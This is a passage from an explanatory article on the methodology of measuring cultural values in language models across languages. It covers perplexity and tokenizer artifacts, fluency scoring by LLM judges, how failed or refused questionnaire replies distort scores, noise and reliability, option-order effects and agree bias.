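where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens each time.

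One way to use perplexity is to have a separate model measure how predictable the replies are. But predictable text can still be poor. A vague sentence like "family and happiness both matter, and every situation is different" is very predictable, and a reply that keeps repeating one phrase becomes more predictable with each repetition. The score may also depend on the values a reply expresses. A model trained mostly on English-language advice may score "follow your heart" as more predictable than "follow your father's wishes", even when both are equally well written.

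The other way is to have the model under test read text by people, which shows how well it has learned the language. Neither use allows a direct comparison between languages. Suppose a model finds an English sentence and its Hindi translation equally probable, but its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) needs twice as many tokens for the Hindi:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole sentence | 1/256 | 1/256 |
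| Tokens | 4 | 8 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Bytes | 20 | 48 |
| Bits per byte | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Total surprise | 8 bits | 8 bits |

By perplexity, the model looks twice as good at Hindi, but only because the same total surprisal is divided among more tokens. The figures are invented, but the token ratio is realistic. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports that, with a standard tokenizer, languages other than English needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tokens as English, depending on the text used to build the tokenizer.

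Counting per byte makes the result depend on the script instead of the tokens. An English letter takes one byte, a unit of computer storage, while a Hindi character takes three, so the Hindi in the example still looks better than it should. Chinese looks worse than it should because it fits a sentence into few characters.

Uneven amounts of training text make this problem worse. A tokenizer trained on little text in a script splits that script into very small pieces, which lowers perplexity in the languages for which the model has the least training data. *Apples to Apples?* shows this with BLOOM, an open multilingual model with well-documented training data. Among Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, BLOOM did best in Russian by perplexity, although little of its training data was Russian. By bits per byte, it did worst in Chinese, which had the second-largest share of its training data.

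The paper proposes giving the model the same content in each language and adding up the total surprise, without dividing by the number of tokens or bytes. For BLOOM, this ranked the languages in line with their shares of the training data. The paper also tested 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with matching texts. Perplexity fell as the number of tokens rose (a rank correlation of −0.93), and bits per byte fell as the number of bytes rose (−0.94), while total surprise had no significant correlation with either count. The rankings stabilized at about 500 sentences. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) recommends parallel texts for comparing tokenizers for much the same reason.

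Using total surprise still means assuming that a sentence and its translation carry the same amount of information. It also requires texts with the same meaning, so it can measure a model's command of Hindi but can't compare open-ended advice in Hindi and English.

Within one language, bits per byte is a more defensible measure, though still a rough one. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that even untrained models get different scores with different tokenizers. It also compares 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Bits per byte on a grammar test had almost no correlation with scores on that test (+0.02), and the strongest of four such correlations, for maths problems, was −0.30. Strong correlations were unlikely, though, because the versions were all about equally good. Small differences in bits per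 byte mean little, but a large one may still separate a good model from a bad one.

### Comparing with human text in the same language

Another partial remedy is to compare texts within each language. An evaluator can have one model score Hindi advice by people and Hindi advice by the chatbot, and report the difference between their scores in standard deviations. *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for spotting invented facts, similarly rescales each model's perplexities before comparing models, so that the perplexities for the words of the user's question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

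Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, did without perplexity. They had models write descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and measured how far the vocabulary and sentence structures were from those of natively written Wikipedia texts. Since two sets of human texts differ as well, they measured that difference as a baseline. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with lower values closer to human text:

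| | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, human baseline | 23.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| Vocabulary, Llama | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 |
| Sentence structure, human baseline | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Sentence structure, Llama | 16.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

Llama's vocabulary was about twice as far from the baseline in Chinese and French as in English, as one would expect of a model trained mostly on English. But its sentence structures were furthest from human ones in English, so which language it writes most naturally depends on the measure.

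The vocabulary measure also has a weakness when the texts are advice. A reply about "your choice" uses different words from a reply about "your family", so a difference in vocabulary could partly reflect a difference in values. The sentence structure measure is less affected. Both measures describe a large collection of texts and can't identify a single bad reply.

### Errors and breakdowns

Counting errors takes little effort, and the counts are easy to check. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects the answers people get from chatbots, measures fluency partly by spelling and capitalization. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tracked grammar alongside bias when they compressed models to save memory.

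However, a plain count treats all errors alike. A wrong word ending may not bother anyone, while a missing "not" can turn "you should not marry him" into the opposite advice. A reply can also be free of errors and still be stiff or beside the point, like the Korean reply about work visas. Grammar checkers are also weakest in small languages, where an evaluator most needs them.

An evaluator can measure repetition by computing the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once in a reply. They can measure gibberish by counting words that appear in no dictionary, stray symbols, and pieces of the prompt copied into the answer. They should count replies in the wrong language separately, since *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) distinguishes them from replies that are in the right language but sound foreign. These rates help find replies that no one should score for values.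 They will mostly be close to zero for the best current models, but those models may still write better in some languages than in others.

### Ratings by language models and native speakers

A language model can rate a text's overall fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model's fluency ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human raters, but its ratings for following instructions agreed less. When one text responded to "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief", the model accepted this as an answer but the humans did not. Such a model might also accept the work-visa reply.

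Language models' ratings of text are less dependable in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of work on multilingual judging, describes one study in which models agreed significantly less with people when rating Bengali and Odia text. The developers of another system noticed that their rating models tended to prefer English replies even when the user had asked for another language.

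Native speakers can miss patterns in a text, even though they are the natural authority on whether it sounds right. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell speeches originally given in German from speeches translated into German, with over 99% accuracy. It labelled 60.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German passages as translated. A native speaker who read single sentences labelled none of Gemini's as translated, though the sample was small and the speaker was one of the paper's authors. The gap makes sense because the classifier relied on features such as the frequency of *auch* ("also"), which is less common in translated German, and a single sentence isn't wrong for lacking it.

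Text can also sound translated without being badly written. Valentini and colleagues found fewer signs of translation in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, although models have much less Greek and Pashto text to learn from. The researchers suggest that the models may also have been trained on fewer translations in those languages.

### How to word a fluency rating

Some "fluency" scores also measure content. The second fluency measure in *Lost in Translation* averages five ratings from an essay-marking scheme, one of which covers topic relevance and the development of ideas. A reply that develops an argument for personal freedom could therefore score as more fluent than a short reminder of one's duties.

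*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) separates the two better. Its human raters first judged whether an Estonian dialogue made sense, then graded the language from 3 (could pass as the work of fluent speakers) to 0 ("Reading this gave me an aneurysm"). But they were judging whether the text was "fluent, human-written Estonian", and a fluent text can still have the recognizable style of a chatbot.

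Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, published a more careful prompt. It defines each grade by the effect on the reader: a 4 has small slips that one can read straight past, while a 3 makes the reader slow down or reread. It then lists what the rater must ignore, including relevance, accuracy, helpfulness, length and formality. An evaluation of values needs a few more exclusions. For example:

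> Rate how well this reply reads in Hindi, from 1 (garbled and very hard to read) to 5 (natural throughout). Consider only grammar, word choice and whether the sentences connect. Ignore what the reply recommends, whether you agree with it, whether it takes a position at all, and how direct, formal or polite it is. A reply that gives no advice can still get a 5. Take off points only for problems that would make a native speaker slow down.

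Under these instructions, a vague reply in good Hindi gets a 5, as it should. Whether it gives usable advice needs a separate rating, which is harder to keep free of values. The relevance prompt by Anand and colleagues gives evasive replies its lowest grade, but the Arabic speakers who complained about Gemini's neutrality saw declining to take sides as a stance.

A rater asked to judge one aspect of a text may let other aspects affect its rating. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, one at a time. Most of the correlations between its four ratings were much higher than those between human experts' ratings, and its explanations mentioned criteria it wasn't supposed to be judging. GPT-4 had similar problems.

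*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that language models still show a *halo* effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises the ratings for others. After controlling for the overall quality of each essay, ratings of different traits by the same model correlated at 0.26 on average, and at 0.49 for the worst of twelve models. One group of trained human raters showed almost no halo, while another showed about as much as the average model.

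A sound fluency score can still correlate with content, because people who write or speak well often have more to say. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) built a score for English learners only from features related to fluency. The score correlated at 0.68 or more with all ten of the human examiners' criteria, including how logical the speaker was. After the examiners' overall mark was controlled for, the correlation with fluency stayed positive (0.44) and the one with logic became slightly negative (−0.17). To find out what a score measures, evaluators therefore need texts in which fluency and content vary independently.

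### Whose idea of good writing?

Even a rater who follows the instructions perfectly needs a standard of good writing, and standards come from particular groups of people. An early example is the automatic filter OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3 in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description. It had learned to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web pages, so "high quality" meant resembling the first three.

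They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local house prices went with a rise of about one percentage point. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores.

The scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored equally well, and the correlation with examiners' marks for English essays was only 0.12. Among opinion pieces, those with a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 points lower. A filter like this would be a poor way to assess personal advice, which often uses "you".

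Directness is a more serious problem for research on values. Hu and colleagues made texts less fluent partly by using the passive voice ("A call will be made to Brian by Josh") and inverting word order. This fits the advice in many English style guides. But in other languages an indirect construction may be the normal way to be polite, and readers may find the direct version crude.

Suppose a quality score takes off a point whenever a reply softens its recommendation. "Tell your parents no" gets a 5 in English, and "it may be worth thinking about how your parents would feel" gets a 4 in Korean, although both are well written. An evaluator who compares only replies that scored 5 will exclude the softened Korean ones. If those were also the more collectivist ones, the measured difference in values between the languages shrinks or disappears, and the evaluator attributes it entirely to quality,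 even though the quality score already included part of what they wanted to measure.

It helps to have native speakers set the quality standard for their own language, and to rate directness on a separate scale. The evaluator can then check whether quality scores fall as directness falls, and decide and state whether directness counts as a value or a matter of style.

### A crossed validation set

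The best check on a quality score is a small set of texts that express the same position fluently and clumsily, and the opposite position both ways. For the woman whose parents have arranged her marriage, the four replies might be:

- **Individualist, fluent**: "The decision is yours. Tell your parents kindly that you will not marry him."
- **Individualist, clumsy**: "Decision it is of you. To parents you tells kindly that you not will marrying him."
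- **Collectivist, fluent**: "Your parents know you well. Accept the match and give the marriage time."
- **Collectivist, clumsy**: "Parents of you knows you good. Accept you the match and to marriage gives time."

A good quality score should differ between the fluent and clumsy versions and stay the same when the position changes. A good value score should do the reverse. Here are invented results for two scores of each kind, all on scales from 1 to 5, with 5 the most fluent or the most individualist:

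| Reply | Good quality score | Faulty quality score | Good value score | Faulty value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist, fluent | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Individualist, clumsy | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Collectivist, fluent | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Collectivist, clumsy | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The faulty quality score adds a point to individualist replies at both levels of fluency, so using it to adjust for quality would remove part of a real difference in values.

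The faulty value score is easier to overlook. Clumsy writing pulls the scores for both positions towards the middle, shrinking the distance between them from 3 points to 1. The average is still 3 for both fluent and clumsy replies, so fluency seems to make no difference. This fault would make a model look moderate in every language it writes badly. An evaluator therefore has to check the effect of fluency separately for each position.

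Both halves of the test matter, because a score that gives every text a 3 would stay steady without measuring anything. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that rated texts. On scales where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.945 for staying steady under superficial changes but only 0.319 for responding to changes in what they were supposed to measure.

An evaluator can sum up a score's performance in one number by subtracting its unwanted movement from its wanted movement. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) uses a subtraction of this kind to check whether pushing a model towards one value also moves others. For the faulty quality score, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 3 for the good one. Relying on this number alone is risky because unwanted movements can average out to zero,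 as they do for the faulty value score.

The set needs many dilemmas, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one. Wrong verb forms, swapped words and spelling mistakes, which Hu and colleagues used, are suitable ways to make a text clumsy, but passives and inversions are unsuitable because they also make it less direct. Native speakers should then confirm that each clumsy version still recommends the same thing, because the errors can easily obscure the recommendation. Clumsy replies from real models are also worth including, because their faults may be quite different from deliberate mistakes.

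Passing the test in English is only weak evidence of passing it in Hindi, so each language needs its own set. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four language models the same pairs of answers in English and in Chinese and asked which answer was better. The models' verdicts differed between the two languages on 11% to 14% of the comparisons, and all four models were right less often in Chinese. Translating an English set is risky because a translation model may correct the clumsy versions. Yin had to tell the translating model to preserve every error. Native speakers can avoid this problem by writing the clumsy versions themselves.

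If a language model's fluency ratings fail the test, an evaluator may still be able to correct them. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a small number of human ratings to estimate how features such as length and sentiment make a model's ratings differ from people's, and then remove the effect. The position of each reply could be one of those features. But the correction brings the model's ratings closer to the human ones, so it only helps if the human ratings pass the test too.

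## Failed answers, noise and answering habits in questionnaires

A questionnaire reply is often just a number, so there is no prose to rate. A weak command of the language then shows up as unusable replies, answers that change from one attempt to the next, and habits such as picking the first option when the model hasn't understood the question. All of these have other causes too, and each can change a value score even if the model's clear answers stay the same.

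### Failed replies scored as neutral

Counting unrecognisable replies as a 3, as Zhong and colleagues did, changes scores in a predictable way. If a share *q* of the replies to a question fails and the others average *m*, the recorded average is

recorded average = (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × 3.

For two questions A and B with the same failure rate, the 3s cancel out when we subtract one average from the other:

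recorded difference = (1 − *q*) × (*m*A − *m*B).

Every difference between two questions' average answers therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − *q*. Hofstede's individualism score multiplies two such differences by 35 each, then adds them and a constant. Suppose a model's valid answers average 2 for free time and for interesting work, and 2.75 for job security and for the family's respect. Without the constant, its score is 35 × 0.75 + 35 × 0.75 = 52.5. If 24% of its replies fail, as Llama 2 13B's did at first in Chinese, and count as 3, the score drops to 0.76 × 52.5 = 39.9, although the valid answers are the same.

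The rule would also raise a collectivist score of −52.5 to −39.9, so it makes models on both sides look more moderate. If the same model never failed in English, the failed replies alone would make it appear 12.6 points less individualist in Chinese.

The score can also move the other way if some questions fail more often than others. In the example, if 24% of replies fail only on job security and the family's respect, the score rises to 56.7. If they fail only on free time and interesting work, it falls to 35.7.

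The published scores largely escaped this problem, because the two smaller Llama models ended up answering in English and at least 99% of the other models' Chinese replies were recognisable. But Zhong and colleagues also recorded a 3 for two questions about the respondent's own mental and physical health (questions 15 and 18), whatever the model answered. Both belong to the formula for uncertainty avoidance:

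uncertainty avoidance = 40 × (*m*18 − *m*15) + 25 × (*m*21 − *m*24) + a constant.

The first bracket is then always zero, so the uncertainty avoidance scores of all six models depend on two questions instead of four.

Scoring failures as 3 also makes a model look consistent, since a model that refuses a question ten times gets ten identical scores. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, warn against this kind of scoring. They placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map using ten survey questions, but could not place AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, because it always refused the question about national pride. When they filled in the midpoint for that question as an illustration, the model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. A reader who saw only the map could mistake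 that position for a finding about the model's values.

### Dropping failed replies, or working out bounds

The usual alternative is to drop failed replies. In the individualism example this gives the right score, 52.5, provided that the failed replies would have resembled the valid ones. Here are the results of three treatments, at the rates at which the two smaller Llama 2 models failed in Chinese:

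| Treatment | 7% of replies fail | 24% of replies fail | Assumption about the failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as 3 | 48.8 | 39.9 | They would have been neutral |
| Drop them | 52.5 | 52.5 | They would have resembled the valid ones |
| Work out bounds | 29.2 to 68.4 | −27.3 to 107.1 | None |

The lower bound is the score if every failed reply had been as collectivist as possible, with a 5 (unimportant) for free time and interesting work and a 1 (of utmost importance) for job security and the family's respect. The upper bound reverses these values. Scoring failures as 3 always gives the middle of this range, because 3 is halfway between 1 and 5.

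At a failure rate of 24%, the range is 134 points wide, almost twice the gap between China and the United States in Hofstede's ratings. At 1%, it is less than 6 points wide. So bounds are most useful for showing that a few failures don't matter. When many replies fail, the bounds show how much the result depends on an assumption that the evaluator has to justify.

Dropping failed answers is easiest to defend when the failures are unrelated to what the model would have answered, because averages then stay unbiased. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five models a questionnaire about study habits, and the share of missing answers ranged from 14% (GPT) to 35% (Llama). The paper treats these gaps as random because they depended on a question's position in the questionnaire and not on the answer the model would have given.

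Refusals can exclude some of the most sensitive subjects from a comparison. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama 3.1 8B refused under all 30 wordings of the prompt to say whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. Those questions are among the ones that separate countries most on the map. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, left out of its main analysis every question that at least one model refused completely, so that all the models answered the same questions. The removed questions include the two that people were most reluctant to answer, on their left–right position and on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

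Filling the gaps with predicted answers is hard to do well. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) filled in over five million answers to four American surveys and found that common measures of how well a method predicts answers are poor indicators of how well it fills gaps.

Before deciding how to handle failed replies, the evaluator should find out why they failed. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), models trained only to predict text failed significantly more often than models with further training to follow instructions. Many of the failed replies ignored the required format, while a few from the instruction-trained models were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. A clear answer in the wrong format can still count if someone reads the reply or a program searches it for a valid number, but a refusal can't, however well written it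 is. It helps to report the valid-response rate for each language and separate counts of refusals, replies in the wrong language and replies in the wrong format.

Good models now almost never fail to give a usable answer when the format is simple. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 258,097 questionnaire answers, of which 99.96% were usable. At that rate, the unusable answers could move an individualism score by at most about a tenth of a point in either direction.

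### How noise lowers measured alignment

Valid answers can still vary at random, and a formula shows how much this lowers the correlation between a model's answers and a population's:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(model's reliability × human reliability).

Reliability is the expected correlation between two separate rounds of the same measurement. It is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if there is only noise. Suppose a model's true alignment with a population is 0.6 and the survey of people has a reliability of 0.8. If the model's reliability is 0.9, its measured alignment is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.51. If its reliability is only 0.4, its measured alignment falls to 0.34. So a model that answers consistently in English but erratically in Danish will seem less aligned with Danes than with English speakers, even if its average answers match both groups equally well.

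Noise could explain much of the link that Rystrøm and colleagues found between self-consistency and alignment, in which alignment rose by about 0.06 for every 0.1 of self-consistency. With the figures in the example, differences in noise alone would raise measured alignment by about 0.03 per 0.1 as reliability goes from 0.4 to 0.9, and by nearly 0.06 per 0.1 as it goes from 0.1 to 0.4. The comparison is rough, because the example's true alignment of 0.6 is invented and Rystrøm and colleagues used a rank correlation. But all their models were less consistent than resampled groups of people, whose consistency ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, so noise could have lowered the models' alignment scores substantially.

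Dropping failed replies adds to the noise because it leaves fewer replies per topic. Rystrøm and colleagues spread 300 prompts over 35 topics for each model and language. With 299 valid replies, each topic has eight or nine replies on average, but with 111 it has about three. A model that often fails in a language would therefore get a lower alignment score there even if the failures were random.

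Repeating the questionnaire and averaging the answers can make the results more reliable. If a single round has reliability *r*, the average of *k* rounds has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Fourteen rounds would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.90. Libovický recommends dozens of samples. However, averaging only reduces effects that vary between rounds, so if every round uses the same wording and order of options, their effects remain. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

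An evaluator can also correct for noise by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, 0.34 / √(0.4 × 0.8) gives back 0.6. But if the evaluator underestimates the model's reliability as 0.3 instead of 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.69, so the correction needs good estimates of reliability.

Contreras used the correction to test whether noise was obscuring a relationship between how models describe their behaviour and how they behave. He had 25 models describe themselves on five traits, such as caution and wordiness, and compared the descriptions with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies. The average correlation was 0.09 before correction. The correction raised the correlation for wordiness from 0.40 to 0.71, but the other four stayed between −0.18 and 0.26. Noise could not account for these four weak correlations,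 because the human ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if one existed.

The self-descriptions were also very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 on every trait. A model can therefore answer a questionnaire very consistently even when its answers don't predict what it does. Contreras studied behavioural traits, not cultural values, but consistent answers about values also need to be checked against the advice a model gives.

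### Noise and differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in a model's answers directly with the differences between models. They put ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to twelve models, all in English. For each question, they asked each model ten times with the same prompt and different *seeds*, the numbers that start the random sampling of text. They also tried 30 versions of the prompt, combining a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They then calculated

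noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models.

Each spread is a standard deviation. The last one measures how far apart the twelve models' average answers are. A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers to a question vary more than the models differ from one another.

The researchers excluded three combinations of model and question because of refusals, which left 117. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%) and above 2 in 14. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map. Some countries are that far apart, and the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral tone was about the same. At the other extreme, Qwen 2.5 3B moved by only 0.1.

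The ratio did not consistently fall as models got better. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that larger models may hedge or rephrase a number in ways that their program counted as a different answer, although they have no direct evidence. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the smallest model was above 1 on seven questions, the middle one on none and the largest on two.

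The count depends on how the two kinds of noise are combined. If the seeds and the prompts each produce a spread of 0.6 and the models differ by 1, adding the spreads, as the paper does, gives a ratio of 1.2. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so the standard method combines them as √(0.6² + 0.6²), which gives only 0.85. With that method, some of the 49 combinations might fall below 1. However, the seeds had no effect on Claude's answers in this set-up, so its ratios are probably too low.

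The formula's denominator is a bigger problem for anyone interested in text quality. Nguyen and Ahmad call the spread between models the cultural signal, but it includes differences from any cause, such as poor comprehension. Suppose four models that understand a question average 8, 8, 9 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Their spread is 0.5, so a model with a noise of 1 has a ratio of 2. Now add a fifth model that misreads the question and averages 4. The spread rises to about 1.85 and the same model's ratio drops to 0.54. Its answers are as noisy as before, but they now pass the test because another model misread the question.

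The ratio can also be low even when a model's answers are unstable. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, several models always gave the maximum of 10, and the typical ratio was only 0.57. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer to 25 of the other 29 prompts than it gave to the first.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1. If an evaluator did this separately for each model, GPT-4o's position would depend on four questions and Qwen 2.5 3B's on all ten, so the two positions would no longer measure the same thing. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the ratio for every question and a margin of error for each position. Rewording a difficult question is also risky. The researchers had changed "How important is God" to a question about "the role of God" because AceGPT refused the original. The question's typical ratio was 1.45 with the new wording and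 fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

### The order and format of the options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the layout of a question affects measured values. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same data.

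They found similar instability in a task without questions about values. The models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as long-term and short-term orientation. When the models were asked to give reasons before rating the letters, their preference for long-term orientation changed by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their preference for individualism changed by 0.18, which was not statistically significant. All of these models wrote fluent English, so poor text probably doesn't explain the instability. Unstable answers in a language that a model writes less well are therefore not necessarily a sign of poor command of that language, unless they are clearly less stable than its answers in English.

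Offering a neutral option can completely change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to weigh lives in different countries against each other. Without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as earlier research had found. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The forced choice may have created the preferences, or the neutral option may have hidden them.

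Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers fix their methods in advance so they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result. They don't conclude that such tests are useless, and they accept that values may be stable in narrower circumstances.

Models also choose certain labels or positions more often than others. In research that Didenko and colleagues review, one Llama model chose A for 34.6% of a balanced set of questions and D for only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the habit. In cultural tests with no right answers, researchers can easily mistake this habit for a value.

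The benchmark by Didenko and colleagues offers a model two courses of action and scores how often it picks the more secular or emancipated one. That option came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify it, so a model that always chose the second option would score about 0.91 out of 1 on these items. They kept the order fixed because a pilot had found that order had no substantial effect, but they have no record of how large the pilot was.

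They also report that the models' ranking stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and sampling settings, even when the scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. This is a fair reason to trust rankings more than scores. But they didn't vary the order of the options, and a steady preference for the second option would also produce a steady ranking.

The standard remedy is to present the options in different orders equally often. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it reversed the scale for half of its samples. *CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced the positions of ten options, each representing a different group of cultures, over 2,182 dilemmas and 17 models. The remaining bias was negligible by its statistical measure, but when models chose the option for Confucian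 Asia, it was in the first position 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no influence. Balancing gave each culture an equal share of the benefit from position, though models still favored some positions.

Balancing also makes a model look more moderate, as scoring failures as 3 does. Suppose a model picks the first option on 40% of two-option questions regardless of content, and gives the individualist answer on 80% of the rest. Its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 if the individualist option always comes first, and 0.48 if it always comes second. The balanced average is 0.68, closer to the middle of the scale than the 0.80 for the questions it answers based on content.

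To detect this, an evaluator can ask every question in both orders and count how often the model switches to the other course of action, which in the example would be on 40% of the questions. With two options, this doubles the cost, but it is often more useful than asking twice in the same order. In one comparison that Didenko and colleagues cite, GPT-4's judgments of texts agreed with people's 62.5% of the time when the researchers varied the order, and 60.9% when they spent the same money on repeats.

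### Accepting a statement and its opposite

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. This *agree bias*, which survey researchers call acquiescence, has an effect of around 10% in human surveys, according to an estimate in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). That paper tested language models on 37,975 question variations and found the opposite in English, a bias towards "no".

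Later tests found that the direction of the bias varies between models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no", including current models that reason before answering. An earlier study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), found that none of its models reproduced the whole pattern of human biases, and that all of them reacted to changes in a question that don't affect people's answers. Evaluators therefore have to measure the habit in each model rather than borrow a correction from research on people. The habit can also differ between languages.

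*Reverse-keyed items*, statements for which agreement indicates the opposite value, help distinguish a clear view from an agree bias. A questionnaire might include "Adults should choose whom they marry, whatever their parents think" and "Adults should marry the person their parents choose". Someone with a clear view will agree with one and reject the other, while someone with an agree bias may agree with both.

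Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas for separating the two influences. Let *F* be the average agreement with individualist statements and *R* the average agreement with collectivist ones, both from 1 to 5. Then

individualism = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3.

If a model scores 4.5 on the individualist statements and 3.5 on the collectivist ones, its individualism is 3.5 and its bias is +1. A questionnaire with only the individualist statements would put its individualism at 4.5, and the model would look strongly individualist. One with only the collectivist statements, scored in reverse, would put it at 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and the same model would look mildly collectivist.

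Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models with 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk. Among 20,993 people who took the same personality test, those who agreed more with the forward-keyed items for a trait agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with statements like "I worry about things" also agreed more with statements like "I keep my cool".

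Under their assumptions, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + the correlation) / 2. For the five personality traits, this gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. These figures describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias determines 81–90% of any one answer. The share would also be high if developers had trained all the models to have similar personalities, because little besides bias would then distinguish them. But the bias itself was also larger in models than in the average person.

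Across all 29 scales and tasks, a model's answers looked most consistent on those with few reverse-keyed items. Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with almost no reverse-keyed items, and fell to around zero or below on balanced scales. A high alpha on a values questionnaire with items keyed mostly in one direction may therefore mean only that the model always leans towards the same end of the scale.

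These results come from questionnaires on personality and risk, and the problem may be smaller for some measures of values. Hofstede's individualism formula subtracts answers from one another, so a habit that raises all four answers equally cancels out, though shrinkage from failed replies does not. On the World Values Survey questions about whether something is justifiable, a habit of choosing high numbers would make a model look permissive every time.

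Reverse-keyed items have to be real opposites. Many people would sincerely agree both that parents deserve respect and that adults should make their own decisions, so a model that accepts both may be expressing a balanced view. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, keeping the statements and reversing the answer scale for half of them. This is untested, and they found that reversing the scale for every item doesn't solve the problem.

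Another option is calibration, in which the evaluator first measures how likely the model is to say "yes" to a question without content. Suppose that probability is 0.8, and the probability of "yes" to a real question is 0.9. Dividing by the starting probabilities gives 0.9 / 0.8 for "yes" and 0.1 / 0.2 for "no". Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.69. But this method needs the probability of each answer, which providers of commercial models rarely disclose.

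### Does response bias fall as models improve?

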